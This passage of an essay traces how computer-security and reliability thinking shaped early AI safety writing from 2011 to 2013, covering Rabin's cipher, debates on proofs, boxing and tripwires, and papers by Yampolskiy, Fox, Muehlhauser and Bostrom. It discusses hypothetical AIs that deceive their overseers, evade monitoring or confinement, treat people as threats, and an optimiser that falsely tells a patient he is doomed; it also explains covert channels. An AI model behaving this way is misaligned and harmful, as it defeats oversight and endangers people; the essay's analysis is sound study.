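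The flaw is that such a machine does exist in one place, because Bob can find square roots himself. An attacker who can persuade Bob to decrypt something may use him in the machine's place. With n = 77, which is far too small for real use, the attack goes like this:

1. The human attacker picks 10 and squares it to get 100. Dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 23.
2. He sends 23 to Bob as if it were an encrypted message and gets Bob to reveal the result of decrypting it.
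3. The square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. Bob doesn't know which one the attacker began with, and he returns 45.
4. The attacker subtracts 10 from 45 to get 35 and computes the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77, which is 7. He now knows that 77 = 7 × 11.

The last step works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder, so their difference, (45 − 10) × (45 + 10) = 35 × 55, is a multiple of 77. Neither 35 nor 55 is itself a multiple of 77, so each is divisible by only one of the two primes, 35 by 7 and 55 by 11. If Bob had returned 32, the attacker would have found 11. He would have learned nothing from 10 or 67, but he could have tried again with another number. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand.

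Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, pointed out this attack soon after Rabin's publication. MIRI's post says that it makes the system "much easier" to break, which understates the damage. An attacker who has the primes can do everything Bob can, including decrypting every message that anyone has sent to Bob with the same n. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* calls the cipher completely insecure against such attacks, and notes that they use the same algorithm as the proof of its security.

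Rabin's theorem was still correct. It covers chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker can encrypt any message, as anyone can when n is public. Rivest's attack is a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker also gets the owner to decrypt something. *Cryptocomplexity II* (Rothe, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, also describes the system as secure against the first kind of attack and insecure against the second. It adds that the security result depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved.

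Muehlhauser gives other examples of how attackers get around security proofs. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by studying the error messages from failed attacks. Attackers have also sometimes recovered secrets by measuring the power a computer uses and the radiation it gives off while encrypting, which security proofs usually leave out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof of its central theorem, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, had already written on his computer science blog that attackers could break provably secure systems and had done so. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, concluded more broadly that the unreliability of proofs in practice limits how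 much confidence anyone can place in any belief.

### What each kind of proof leaves open

A formal proof about a chip can fail to protect its users if the specification is wrong or the hardware is faulty. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would always try to be Friendly if its transistors worked as they should, and he acknowledged that a series of cosmic rays could still overwrite the program. Cosmic rays strike at random, and engineers can measure how often they change a stored bit and add spare components and error-correcting codes. Ordinary reliability engineering can therefore deal with most of the hardware problems that such a proof leaves out.

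Rabin's proof left out something an intelligent person could do on purpose. There was a negligible chance that a stranger would accidentally send Bob a number whose square root the stranger already knew, and then compare that root with the one Bob sent back. But once Rivest described the attack, anybody could carry it out, just as criminals could learn the trick with the British bank's cash cards.

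A wrong specification can belong to either group, depending on what the system does with it. The Ariane 5 guidance computer followed its specification when it shut down after the overflow, so a proof that it met that specification would not have saved the rocket. The mistake had no effect until the flight happened to produce the conditions that triggered it. When an AI searches for the highest-scoring option, the search itself may lead it to a similar mistake in its goal, much as the bridge-design program found the odd shape whose strength it miscalculated. The gap in the specification then resembles the one in Rabin's cipher, even if the AI has no hostile intent.

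Muehlhauser had the same two doubts about proofs of security, safety and friendliness. He wrote that people can never be completely certain that the specification captures everything they care about, or that the proof has no errors. He added that friendliness seemed much harder to specify than security or safety, because it takes a good deal of philosophy and people are notoriously bad at philosophy. He suggested in a footnote that the institute might not need to verify a whole AI if only its top layer of control had to meet a formal specification.

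He valued proofs as a complement to testing because he thought they gave more precision than any other method. He summed up MIRI's message on Friendly AI by saying that a design with a proof of correctness might work, and one without a proof "definitely won't work". His examples of proven systems failing support the first claim, but none of them shows that an unproven system must fail. The widely used cipher AES has no proof of Rabin's kind, and people trust it because public attempts to break it have failed for many years. To support the second claim, the post would need the argument about a million changes or something like it, and it gives neither.

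A decade later, *Provably safe systems* (2023) explicitly combined the two traditions, calling for mathematical proof, a security mindset, and designs that remain safe even against adversarial AIs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objected that people always treat predictions of a real-world system's performance as estimates, not guarantees.

### Fox's doubts and the replies

In January 2013, nine months before Muehlhauser's post, Joshua Fox attacked the demand for proof in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, written with Kaj Sotala and posted on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. He described the institute's plan as developing the perfect theory and then turning it into a working AI before anyone else built one, and he doubted both steps.

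Fox argued that a team willing to use heuristics, or imperfect rules of thumb, would probably win the race because it would not have to wait for the theory. The institute's own AI would also need heuristics once somebody tried to build it. Fox compared its future design to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner that its supporters had implemented only as toy systems. The proof might also be wrong. Yudkowsky himself had written a great deal about treating mathematical beliefs as uncertain, and Fox thought the same caution should apply to a proof of friendliness. Even a design that was Friendly in theory would therefore need the same protections as a heuristic AI.

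Fox preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of providing 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of providing complete safety. If 40% safety means a 40% chance of a good outcome, the first strategy succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 10% for the second. He wanted researchers to pursue theory and stopgap measures together, but conceded that theory might deserve priority if the first AI was sure to improve itself explosively soon after its creation.

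Yudkowsky replied that there was "lots of strawmanning going on here". He wrote that the essential idea of Friendly AI was to avoid an independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals at each self-modification, not to achieve some imaginary perfect safety. Over a billion modifications, any such chance would make corruption almost certain. He had seen many heuristic ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working. He believed that their real chance was zero, and that people who aimed for 40% would never examine a design closely enough to find that out.

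"Any" is too strong, because a billion changes at one failure in a trillion would all succeed 99.9% of the time, as the table shows. But his reply exposes a weakness in Fox's calculation, which assumes that somebody can recognise a strategy with a 40% chance. If the true figure is close to zero, so is the product, and the 10% strategy is better. Neither man could show which figure was right. A later commenter in the thread defended the original post, saying that it had already granted the point about explosive self-improvement and that the real disagreement was over whether such an explosion would soon follow the first general AI.

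Yudkowsky was only partly right about strawmanning. Fox had called for developing "theoretical perfection" and stopgaps in parallel, which suggests a more absolute aim than the 2010 summary states, but he had also said that there is no such thing as 100% safety. The institute's language had also contributed to the misunderstanding. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel had taken the institute's view to be that an advanced AI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably lead to disaster. Muehlhauser said that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" and that he had found no example of Yudkowsky using it. A reader later sent him several similar expressions from 2008, including "provably correct Friendly AI", and he added them to his post.

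A self-described professional cryptography research assistant, with no particular interest in AI yet, supported Yudkowsky in a comment. The commenter wrote that no professional cryptographer would hold out hope of perfect safety, even though cryptography is much more formal than AI. The commenter had seen a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal disproved by a counterexample after a student tried to implement it for a thesis, and warned that implementing even a sound theory brings further problems. The comment is good evidence of what cryptographers claim. It also supports Fox's suspicion that a proof of friendliness could be wrong, and therefore his case for having other protections ready.

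Another participant asked what the backup plan was if the proofs failed. The answer was to use several layers of protection, as is usual in security, so that an error in one would not defeat the whole system. One suggestion was boxing, which means confining the AI and watching for signs that its goals have gone wrong. Yudkowsky called it stupid to have a person match wits with a possibly hostile superhuman AI over a text channel. He saw some use in a tripwire that would halt the AI as soon as it formed the goal of deceiving its programmers, before it looked for a way to do so. But an AI that rewrites itself would keep the tripwire only if its goals made it prefer being stopped and examined, and he considered giving it such goals a hard open problem. He accepted such devices as fallbacks that could give builders reason to abandon an approach, but thought it suicidal to use them to patch an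 AI and carry on.

The example of a billion modifications concerned an AI that damages its own goals by accident, but by then the discussion had moved to layers that had to hold against an AI looking for a way through. One commenter argued that an AI would be less likely to beat two fallible layers than either one alone, unless their failures were perfectly correlated. Another replied that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness in all the layers that no human had thought of, making perfect correlation virtually certain. The first commenter called this ascribing magical powers to the AI. They disagreed, in the terms of Littlewood and Strigini's equation, about how much the attacks that defeat one layer overlap with those that defeat the others. A superhuman AI might make that overlap large, but nobody in the thread gave a reason it must be complete.

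## Human attackers or the AI itself: academic papers of 2011 to 2013

The commenters disagreed about how easily a superhuman AI would get past layers of protection, but they all treated the AI as the attacker. In ordinary computer security, the attacker is a person trying to compromise a computer. Academic papers on AI from 2011 to 2013 used security language in both ways, sometimes only a few pages apart. The difference affects whether the AI can help with security. A cleverer AI can better help its owner catch criminals who try to tamper with it, but an owner who fears the AI itself can't rely on what it tells him, and its cleverness makes it harder to guard against.

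*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), a recent attempt to clarify the vocabulary, runs into this difficulty. It assigns unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob will notice if noise on the line has altered it. A human attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum. To stop him, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob know.

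An AI that deliberately worked against its makers would be both a safety problem and a security problem, because its makers didn't intend the harm but the AI did. Lin and colleagues put AIs that pursue the wrong goals under safety, and they list hackers, criminal organisations, agents of states and malicious insiders as adversaries under security. But Alice's checksum wouldn't stop a hostile AI either, and an AI running on her own computer might also be able to read the key. Lin and colleagues also write that early work on AI safety was about protecting humanity from powerful AI, and not narrowly about malicious human attackers. That is a fair summary of its aim, though at least one early paper also considered human attackers.

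### Fooling a luggage scanner

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) was a draft chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The press didn't publish the chapter online until July 2014, but the 2011 draft already contained the passages on attackers and on general AI.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with programs that do a single job, such as checking airline luggage for bombs. A luggage scanner must withstand "human adversaries deliberately searching for exploitable flaws in the algorithm", who might find a shape that stops the program from recognising a pistol packed beside it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that resistance to manipulation is an ordinary criterion in information security, and nearly the only one, but that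 machine learning journals seldom mention it.

Here the attacker is human, and the AI needs protecting. The scanner has no plans and nothing to gain by letting a pistol through. Its makers could run 10,000 ordinary bags through it and learn how often it misses a pistol packed by someone who wasn't thinking about the algorithm. They wouldn't learn how it would cope with a passenger who had studied the algorithm, just as the British bank learned nothing about the flaw in its cash cards from years of honest withdrawals. *X-Adv* (2023) has since shown that this worry is justified for X-ray baggage detectors.

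Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't say what test would satisfy them. But if the scanner has to withstand people who search for its flaws, the obvious check is to have somebody look for those flaws before attackers do.

Before the scanner example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a failure that needs no attacker. A bank uses a program to recommend mortgage applications for approval and withholds the applicants' race from it, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. An auditor might discover that the program relies on addresses, which show who was born in or used to live in poor districts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore want algorithms that people can inspect, such as decision trees, which are much easier to read than a complicated neural network. This remedy may make the scanner's problem worse, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, transparency can help with debugging but also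 show an attacker where the weaknesses are.

### The toaster and the chess program

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use different comparisons for general AI, which could work in many fields as people do. Engineers who build a nuclear reactor imagine particular events, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and make sure that none of them leads to catastrophe. A toaster's designer intends it for bread, but that purpose exists only in the designer's mind, so if somebody puts a cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire.

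Deep Blue's programmers couldn't prescribe its play in advance, because they would have needed a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions. Even a complete list would have contained only moves they thought were good, and they weren't strong enough players to beat Kasparov. So they gave up predicting individual moves and relied on the program's search for winning positions, a property that an inspection might confirm, according to the institute's 2010 summary.

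A general AI would also have to deal with situations that no human had ever encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare it to humanity, which reached the Moon although none of our ancestors had ever faced a vacuum. No list of permitted actions could cover all these situations. Designers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, for instance as actions whose consequences don't harm people, and the AI could meet that specification only by working out the consequences before it acted. Since the designers can't check its behaviour in every setting, they must verify "what the system is trying to do".

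These problems don't require an attacker. Nobody wants the cloth to burn. Kasparov was an opponent, but a program that plans delivery routes would serve as the same kind of example, because it is useful only if it finds routes its programmers hadn't thought of. The machine can find actions its designers can't foresee even if every user is honest and the AI wishes nobody harm.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also warn against expecting a hostile AI. They suspect that people find battles with robot warriors plausible because they have seen so many in films. They write that whether an AI will be good or evil depends on its design. In their view, even an AI that could rewrite all its own code might refuse to become hostile, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

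They would be reassured if an inspection of the AI's design showed that it was looking for solutions people would call ethical. They admit that promising safety on this basis is awkward, like an engineer saying that his aeroplane is very, very safe although he has no idea whether it will flap its wings or inflate itself with helium. To distinguish such a promise from an alchemist's, they want a procedure that never calls an AI safe unless it is, but they don't explain how to build one.

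The task is harder than the Deep Blue example suggests. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but no such rules define "not harmful to humans". After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, the team improved it and played him again the next year. The one-chance requirement, if it holds, rules out a second attempt. Knowing what a machine is trying to do also doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Deep Blue tried to win the games it lost, and an AI that was trying to avoid harm could misjudge the consequences of an action.

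An AI could even do harm by working as its makers specified. If Archimedes had built a lasting AI with the fixed morals of ancient Greece, it would still treat slavery as acceptable. Random changes to its morals would not have helped, since most would have been foolish. Reliability engineering usually aims to keep a system to its specification, and Archimedes's AI would have met that aim for more than two thousand years.

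The word "ethics" in the title covers the bank's program, the scanner and the general AI without specifying a threat. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument about general AI concerns designers who can't foresee how their system will behave, rather than attackers, as in the scanner example. That problem is closer to reliability engineering, although they say it will take a different way of thinking from checking power plant software for bugs.

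### Yampolskiy's safety engineering

Yampolskiy came to the subject from computer security. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds*, he recalled that his doctoral research looked for ways to tell programs from people by their behaviour. One use was catching the bots that had overrun online poker rooms, which he knew about because he was running a few himself. He also said that most of his tools for working on intelligent systems came from security. Yet in 2011 he proposed calling the new field "AI Safety Engineering".

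Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argues that it is a mistake to build machines that make moral decisions, because people don't share a single ethical code and a machine that behaved like a person would sometimes behave immorally. He wanted machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead. He made this proposal at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and the paper came out in a Springer volume two years later. In an interview with Muehlhauser for MIRI, he compared this approach to product design, in which the maker's only concern is liability and the question is whether the product strictly follows its formal specifications.

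The paper sets the new field the "grand challenge" of finding a safety mechanism that still works after an AI has improved itself through thousands of generations without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check. The problems Yampolskiy describes are ones of error and chance. He warns that errors multiply as a system becomes more complex, that a single bug would violate every guarantee, and that even a correct design could fail later because of defective hardware or a short circuit.

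Joshua Fox, then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, helped him expand the paper. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) appeared online in the philosophy journal *Topoi* that August and in print the following year. Yampolskiy and Fox borrow from several fields:

| Proposal or requirement | Field it comes from | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review research on general AI | medicine | researchers start a dangerous project |
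| A proof of safety for every upgrade | formal verification | the design contains an error |
| Protection from hardware defects and short circuits | reliability engineering | a random fault changes the AI |
| Confinement | computer security | the AI gets out |
| Artimetrics, the identification of programs and robots | computer security | a program disguises what it is |

The review boards are meant to restrain human researchers. Yampolskiy and Fox found some encouragement in the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA and banned certain dangerous experiments. They write that scientists have largely kept to the rules, although breaking them could have given them a competitive advantage.

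In the last two rows of the table, the threat is the AI itself. Yampolskiy and Fox describe confinement as a computer security challenge and a stopgap that might fail against a superintelligence. Artimetrics starts with simpler opponents. It describes malicious software as some of the most powerful AI of its time and expresses the hope that methods improved in step with these adversaries may one day cope with much more powerful AIs.

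This plan begins with human attackers, because people write malicious software, and ends with an AI that hides its own identity. The change matters because defenders learn from such a contest only if they survive each new trick and have time to respond, as a bank can with card fraud. If a single escape by an AI would be irreversible, practice against human criminals might not last long enough to help.

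### From law-abiding robots to side effects

Yampolskiy's conference paper approvingly quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that people could live well among far more capable robots as long as everyone followed the same law. In their version of the paper, Yampolskiy and Fox quote the same passage but call its extension to superhuman machines incorrect. They argue that an AI much stronger than the state could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would have no use for anything people could offer in return for good behaviour.

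The conference paper also predicts that superintelligent machines will enter into "direct competition" with people and eventually dominate them. Yampolskiy and Fox write that the danger is extinction, not domination. The desire to dominate others evolved in people and other animals because it helped them survive, and a superintelligence would have little reason to rule people it didn't need. It would probably use up the resources people live on. Yampolskiy and Fox criticise Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose manifesto Yampolskiy had quoted in the earlier version, for assuming that the machines would be adversaries. Yudkowsky had criticised a similar assumption in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he gave the name "adversarial attitude" to treating an AI as a person whose rebellion or betrayal people have to prevent.

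They still expected such an AI to be very hard to control. A superintelligence whose goals left people out could probably outwit any constraint, and it might pretend to be benevolent. They write that the appearance of benevolence would do more harm than good if the AI could deceive people better than people could check its claims. So they regarded rules and barriers as inadequate and wanted an AI that wants to cooperate. In their account, the builders cause the failure by giving the AI the wrong goals, and that mistake creates the need for security. The phrase "safety engineering" in the title fits the mistake well, but it doesn't convey that engineers might also have to deal with a machine that deceives them.

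Yampolskiy and Fox said that proof, "preferably with mathematical certainty", would reassure them, but they acknowledged obstacles. One is a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. If it could prove that sentence for every P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system can't do that, so no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that everything it proves is true.

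This matters when an AI builds a more capable successor that reasons in the same formal system and acts only on what it has proved safe. Before approving the successor, the AI would want to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, but Löb's theorem rules out that kind of general guarantee. Chip designers avoid the problem because their proof-checking program doesn't have to prove its own reliability. Yampolskiy and Fox say only that the theorem may make such proofs impossible for an AI. They mention early attempts to get around related problems, but admit that nobody could yet prove that an AI would keep its goals. Fox evidently took these difficulties seriously, since five months later he attacked the institute's reliance on proof in his LessWrong post.

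Yampolskiy was even more pessimistic in his interview for MIRI, saying that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that safety engineering would at best delay the trouble. He added that all programs have bugs and can be hacked or suffer hardware failures. Of these problems, only hacking involves a human attacker, but he did not suggest that it needed separate treatment.

Yampolskiy also doubted that a Friendly AI would stay Friendly. He argued that many people grow up with serving God as their highest goal, and some of them reason their way out of it as adults. A superintelligence might likewise come to see its fondness for humans as a bias. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, agreed that people do this, but replied that an AI with a rational-agent design would judge everything by its final goals and so wouldn't discard them as irrational. He accepted that even such an AI might sometimes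 change its goals. If Yampolskiy is right, a well-made AI could turn into an opponent even if its builders made no mistakes. His only evidence comes from human minds, which may be a poor guide to machines of a different design, but Muehlhauser also had no working machine to support his view.

Yampolskiy's later work draws more openly on security. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) rate the failures of narrow AI about as serious as those in cybersecurity, but the failures of general AI as fundamentally different in impact. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) concludes that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to prevent every one, which he considers unachievable. This adds the one-chance requirement to the security comparison. In the 2018 podcast, he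 also described how a human attack on an AI could lead to an attack by the AI, since somebody might flip a few bits in a well-aligned, friendly system and get "the exact opposite".

### An article without engineers

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013) compares AI to other minds rather than to a bridge, a reactor or a cipher. The short article appeared online in the philosophy magazine *Think* on 17 December 2013, about two months after Muehlhauser had discussed Rabin's cipher on MIRI's blog. It argues that if far more intelligent aliens arrived, our future would depend on what the aliens wanted, and that we might be unable to negotiate with a superintelligent AI, just as chimpanzees can't negotiate with us. Muehlhauser and Bostrom also object to the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that we think of robots as our "mind children", because such children might kill their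 parents.

Their only reference to a large engineering project is a quotation from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. The quotation explains why AI builders might neglect safety, but not how the AI would fail.

In the failure Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe, the AI has goals that people don't share. An AI with almost any final goal, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, would want more resources, including the ones people live on. It wouldn't hate anyone, but it would correctly understand that people object to losing their resources, and would therefore see them as "a threat to be mitigated however possible". In Yampolskiy and Fox's account, people die because the AI uses up what they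 need. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that the AI would act against people on purpose because they might stop it. Their paper makes the fewest engineering comparisons and comes closest to describing the AI as an attacker.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom's reasoning gives an optimiser a motive to act against the people around it, which the program searching for cheap bridges lacked. The reasoning works best for goals that more resources always serve, such as a long mathematical search. An AI that only had to add up one column of figures would seem to gain little from seizing a power station. They extend the reasoning to "almost any" goal, a claim too broad to defend in seven pages.

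They also think the change could come suddenly, partly because of what they call a computing overhang. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years while researchers struggle to write the software for general intelligence. If the software arrives twenty years late, the same money will run about a thousand copies of the AI instead of one. People would then have little time to correct a mistake. Like Yampolskiy and Fox, Muehlhauser and Bostrom wouldn't rely on confinement, though they accept it as an extra precaution during development.

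Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe an AI that begins with no feelings about people and opposes them only because they are in its way, although "Friendly" in their title may suggest that the alternative is an enemy. The word fits their remedy, which is to give the AI goals that include human welfare. One suggestion is an algorithm that would work out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. The article lists unsolved technical questions, such as how an AI could keep its goals when its picture of the world changes. Even if researchers answered them all, builders would still have to show that their AI had the goals they intended, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom don't say what evidence would be enough.

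## The security mindset and safety-critical software at MIRI, 2013

In *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, a short post on MIRI's blog dated 31 July 2013, Muehlhauser complained that people who wrote about machine ethics and AI safety often seemed to ask "How will this solution work?" when they should have asked how it would fail. He took the habit of asking the second question from computer security and illustrated it with a long quotation from Schneier. Over the next three months he also discussed safety-critical software, such as the programs in pacemakers and autopilots, and compared AI to a robot on its way to Mars. Engineers in those fields mostly worry about accidents.

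### SmartWater and a borrowed question

In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, a column for *Wired*, Schneier (2008) remembers opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card for the buyer's address. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, while Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

Schneier's other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier linked to its owner. People are supposed to paint it on their valuables as proof of ownership. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. The liquid would work as designed and the police would read the identifier correctly, but they would wrongly infer that Schneier owned the goods. An honest owner might get the liquid on a neighbour's bicycle by accident, but wouldn't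 then report the bicycle stolen.

Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". Further on, he complains that designers don't stop to notice how their systems "might fail or be made to fail". That phrase distinguishes failures that happen on their own, such as a worn part breaking, from failures that somebody causes. Muehlhauser's question about how a solution will fail doesn't preserve this distinction.

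Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI looked for the security mindset in people it might hire. Such people would ask "Can I find a way to break this result?" and why a formalism might not quite capture what we care about. The first is a question an attacker would ask, while the second is closer to an engineer's worry that the specification is wrong. He added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of results that might help with AI "security, safety, reliability, or 'friendliness'". His advice to look for holes applies to all these kinds of claim, but the list doesn't make clear whether the AI needs protection from intruders or from faults, or whether people need protection from the AI. *AI safety mindset*, a page on the later reference site Arbital, uses the same quotation from Schneier but distinguishes a human adversary who seeks out flaws from an AI that finds unforeseen ways to optimise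 its goal.

### A cure that costs nothing

The post's one AI example concerns a proposed safe question-answering system. The AI would be very good at prediction, and its only action would be to give people written answers that it predicted would achieve their stated goals. LessWrong contributor Viliam Bur imagined a patient asking it for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI tells him that he can't, that he will soon die whatever he does, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

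Suppose the honest answers are a drug that cures 90% of patients for £500 and an operation that cures 98% for £20,000. The hopeless prognosis scores 100% and costs nothing, so the programmers can't remove it by changing how much weight the AI gives to cost.

Every part of this system works. The prediction is right, the text appears on the screen, and the patient understands it. A better predictor would only make the AI more certain of how the patient will react. Someone who later checked the AI's forecasts might count this one as a success, because the patient did die soon. The programmers' mistake was to score answers by whether the disease would be gone, without requiring that the patient survive or that the answer be true.

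The AI in Bur's example is an optimiser that finds a bad answer with a high score. A human swindler who wanted the patient dead could send him the same message, but the AI has no goal of harming the patient and nobody has tampered with it, so the failure comes from search rather than chance or attack. Restricting the system to text was supposed to make it safe, but this doesn't prevent harm that comes from what the reader does next.

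The example shows that the proposal can fail, but not how often it would. Real patients ask for second opinions, so a predicted success rate of 100% is too high. The programmers could also require true answers, which Muehlhauser doesn't discuss. This would rule out the false prognosis, but the AI could still choose true statements for their effect on the reader.

### The wrong car

Engineers were asking how things fail long before Schneier wrote his column. The US military issued a procedure in 1949 for failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in reliability engineering. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure and what effects it would have. In a common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection in time, and multiplies the three scores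 to get a rough order in which to deal with the failures.

Schneier's column contains a suitable case. A student on a computer security course at the University of Washington wrote that she had collected her car from a dealership after its service by giving the attendant only her last name. This step could fail if the attendant handed over somebody else's car. The scores below are invented, but they show how the same failure looks with two different causes:

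| | Two honest customers are both called Smith | A thief gives a customer's name |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 8 |
| Frequency | 2 | 4 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2 | 9 |
| Product | 12 | 288 |

The honest Ms Smith notices that she has the wrong car and brings it back. The thief picks a name that will get him an expensive car, and he has no reason to report the mistake. The frequency score for the thief is also the least reliable number in the table, because more thieves will come as people learn about the weakness, while the number of customers called Smith will not change as a result.

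So the question in Muehlhauser's post isn't specific to security. A team doing failure analysis can include the thief, but it will leave him out if it thinks only of worn parts and honest mistakes. The method could also catch Bur's failure, provided the team listed the AI's goal and asked what would happen if the AI achieved it. A team that examined only the predictor and the screen would find both working properly and miss the failure.

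An attacker can also combine failures that look harmless one at a time, whereas a basic failure analysis takes each one separately. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of companies that sent email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com. They didn't own that domain and presumably thought it didn't matter where the replies went. Somebody registered it and began receiving their misdirected mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The post's advice was to remove such oddities even when nobody can think of a way to exploit them.

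Some readers denied that security people think differently from other good engineers. One wrote that a few billion chance events produce more devious failures than any human adversary, and that he analysed all failures as if they were deliberate attacks. Another described a program that marks the beginning and end of an attached file with a random 32-byte string. The string is so unlikely to occur in the file by accident that a programmer needn't check for it. But if the program makes the string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, a person who knows these can predict the string and plant it in the file. He estimated that this could raise the chance of the string occurring in the file from one in 2^192 to one in a hundred or more. The first reader's method would find this weakness only if he also considered what an attacker might know.

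### Black boxes and pacemakers

Muehlhauser turned to accidents in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which MIRI published on 25 August 2013. It sets out a common view among people who build safety-critical software. Engineers can gain some confidence in a system through black-box testing, which examines only its inputs and outputs, but they have more ways to check it if they can also see how it works. AI's most useful methods, such as neural networks, are often its least transparent. Evolved programs are also hard to understand because they often contain irrelevant parts that hide the functional ones.

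Systems that reason with written logical statements are easier to inspect, and engineers can formally verify some of them. Muehlhauser lists verified software in flight control, railways and pacemakers, but also quotes specialists on the limits of verification. Even in IBM's CICS, a well-known case, developers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system. John Fox, a specialist in medical AI (not the Joshua Fox who criticised MIRI's reliance on proof), warned in 1993 about incomplete specifications. He also listed temporary hardware faults, user errors, mismatched software versions and trouble with connected databases as causes of failure, all of which can happen without anyone intending harm.

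The post suggests putting more money into transparent methods and into making opaque ones easier to inspect. Muehlhauser doubted that the ranking would hold for large systems. A logical AI with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but he didn't know whether this would still be true at 100,000 of each. He also asked how much depends on the display people use to inspect a system, and mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, his announcement of the post on a discussion forum, he invited readers to say which parts of the common view didn't apply well to general AI. One difference is that an AI, unlike a pacemaker, might influence what its inspectors see.

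Muehlhauser also interviewed specialists for MIRI's blog, and two interviews from 2014, just after the period, help distinguish accidents from attacks. In one, Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of the operating system kernel seL4, told him that anything that makes a system easier for people to think about will also help them verify it. A proof like seL4's covers every input the specification allows, so it holds whether a dangerous input comes from a careless user or a hostile one.

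The other interview was with Roger Schell, a veteran of US military computer security, about research that pays off only after many years. MIRI later cited the interview in a post on safety engineering for general AI. The post also gave the example of covert channels, which researchers studied decades before anyone saw them used. A covert channel lets one program pass information to another by a route not designed for communication. For example, a program with access to a secret could keep the processor busy to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0, while a second program times its own work to read the message. An engineer concerned with accidents would see only a computer that sometimes runs slowly. A proof like Klein's does not cover this channel unless the specification includes timing.

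### Building for safety from the start

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with three critics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the edited and partly paraphrased transcript.

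Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an AI safe by handing a set of results to a project that was about to destroy the world. The project would need to have worked with enough concern "from the ground up". Muehlhauser offered autopilot software as an imperfect analogy. Its designers need guarantees about what the system won't do, so they choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted to solve a problem cheaply. He expected the quickest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs, not designed with such guarantees in mind.

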